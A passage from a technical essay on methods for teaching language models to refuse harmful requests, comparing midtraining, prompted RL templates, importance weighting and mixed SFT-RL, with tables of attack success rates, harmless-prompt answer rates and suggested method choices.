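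OpenAI's midtraining experiment, described earlier, used documents that Tice and colleagues had published, and the documents' effects mostly faded outside multiple-choice questions. In conversations, a model trained on documents about good AI systems and one trained on documents about bad AI systems both scored at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

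These models had no safety training, so they were in effect helpful-only. They would have been ideal for measuring whether documents raise the refusal prior, but OpenAI didn't report refusal rates. The most direct evidence is still the drop in harmful completions reported in *Safety Pretraining*. A developer who tries this approach should measure refusals again after helpfulness training, because that training might undo the gain.

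### Putting instructions in the prompt during RL

An easier way to get refusals is to ask for them in the training template. *AlphaAlign* does this with a template that includes "Sorry, I can't comply" as suggested wording for unsafe requests. Zhang and colleagues chose the template partly to make correct answers more likely at the start of RL.

Most of the experiments used models that already refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but one used Qwen2.5-3B, a base model. Rewarded only for using the right format and refusing the right requests, this model learned to refuse disguised harmful requests that the official chat version answered. It also refused fewer harmless prompts as training went on.

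This is the closest published example of RL teaching a base model to refuse without demonstrations. It doesn't show whether RL can work when the model almost never refuses at the start. The researchers don't report the model's refusal rate before RL, with or without the template, and the template supplied the exact words that the reward accepted.

RL with the full reward, which also scores helpfulness, compared well with SFT on the chat version of the same model. The table shows how often PAIR attacks succeeded and how often the model properly answered harmless prompts from the CoCoNot test.

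| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89% |
| SFT on stock refusals | 12% | 87% |
| SFT on safety reasoning | 9% | 75% |
| RL with the template | 5% | 91% |

The results varied by model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost about eight points on school mathematics after the same RL, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 93% of the harmless prompts, down from 96%. The template also encourages curt refusals, which RL then makes more common.

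The main difficulty is removing the instructions later. Suppose a policy in the prompt raises the refusal rate in the two-option model from 0.1% to 90%. A developer can use the prompted answers in three ways.

1. Keep the policy in the prompt for both sampling and updating. The push towards refusing is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 instead of 0.001, but it acts on the model's behaviour with the policy. Behaviour without the policy improves only if the learning carries over.
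2. Sample with the policy but update the model without it. The push of 0.09 now acts on the behaviour that the developer wants to change. However, the answers no longer come from the distribution that RL is updating, which is the mismatch that *RULE* blames for its poor result. The push also stays at 0.09 however often the unprompted model refuses, so nothing in the formula tells training when to stop.
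3. Correct for the mismatch by multiplying each answer's contribution by its probability without the policy, divided by its probability with it. For a refusal, this weight is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. The average push falls back to 0.001. The correction supplies the missing samples but leaves the tiny gradient.

A more promising plan is to include the policy in every prompt at first, then drop it from a growing share of prompts once the model also refuses without it. Alternatively, the developer could run RL with the policy in the prompt and then use context distillation to train the model to behave the same way without it, which moves the supervised stage to the end instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their models behave without the template, so both plans still need testing on refusals. The developer could also keep the policy in the prompt permanently, which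 avoids the problem but makes every request longer, and the model may stop refusing if someone removes the policy.

### Mixing demonstrations into RL

The developer can also run SFT and RL at the same time. At each training step, Bansal and colleagues calculate one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of demonstrations, both starting from the same parameters, and apply the average of the two. Each update has its own optimiser, so the size of one doesn't distort the scaling of the other.

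When refusals are rare, nearly all of the push toward refusing would come from the demonstrations at first. In the two-option model with plain gradients, SFT's push is 0.999 and RL's is 0.001 at a refusal rate of 0.1%. The pushes are 0.5 and 0.25 at 50%, and 0.10 and 0.09 at 90%. The demonstrations therefore get learning started without a separate warm-up stage, and RL's share of the push grows as refusals become more common. Separate optimisers change these proportions, but they can't create a reward signal when no rollout succeeds.

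In the mathematics experiments, this method had the highest chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries among methods that used one solution per problem. It also preserved general abilities, while every method with a separate SFT stage lost five to eight points on unrelated tests. But it did worse on first tries than either direct RL or SFT, which doesn't match the claim in the paper's abstract that the method does best across metrics. For refusals, the first answer matters more than the best of 32, so the method's main advantage may be of little use.

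The demonstrations also pull the model towards their wording throughout the run. If they are curt or too cautious, RL has to counteract their influence at every step, whereas after a warm-up they no longer have a direct influence. Reducing their weight as refusals become common would limit this problem. Bansal and colleagues used equal weights throughout and left such schedules to future work.

Other researchers put the demonstration inside the RL update. One version adds a written answer to the group of rollouts. If that answer is a refusal that scores 1, and the other seven answers comply and score 0, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the model had sampled it. Another version supplies the start of a written answer and lets the model finish it. That might suit refusals well, because the opening words often determine whether a model declines. Most experiments with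 these methods concern mathematical reasoning. A developer would have to check that the model can still begin a refusal without help.

All of these mixed methods still need demonstrations. They eliminate the separate warm-up stage but make each RL step more complicated. A developer also can no longer test the model between warm-up and RL to see which one caused a problem.

### Choosing a method

The table combines this evidence with suggested thresholds for measured refusal rates. These thresholds are inferences and have not been tested. The refusal prior is the model's refusal rate in the category of harmful requests it refuses least often, measured in the prompt format that RL will use. A detailed reward distinguishes a good refusal from a curt or evasive one, while a simple reward checks only for a refusal or for the absence of harmful content. Every option also needs harmless prompts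 in RL.

| Refusal prior | Demonstrations | Reward | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Any | Detailed | RL without a warm-up |
| Above 5% | Good | Simple | A short warm-up to teach the form of a good refusal |
| Above 5% | Poor or none | Simple | A better reward, then RL |
| 0.1% to 5% | Good | Either | A pilot RL run, then a short warm-up if refusals don't spread |
| 0.1% to 5% | Poor or none | Detailed | RL with a policy in the prompt, then gradual removal of the policy |
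| 0.1% to 5% | Poor or none | Simple | New demonstrations written with a policy in the prompt, then a short warm-up |
| Below 0.1% | Good | Either | A short warm-up |
| Below 0.1% | Poor or none | Either | New demonstrations written with a policy in the prompt, then a short warm-up |
| Below 0.1%, even with a policy in the prompt | None | Either | Demonstrations from a stronger model, or further pretraining on examples of refusals |
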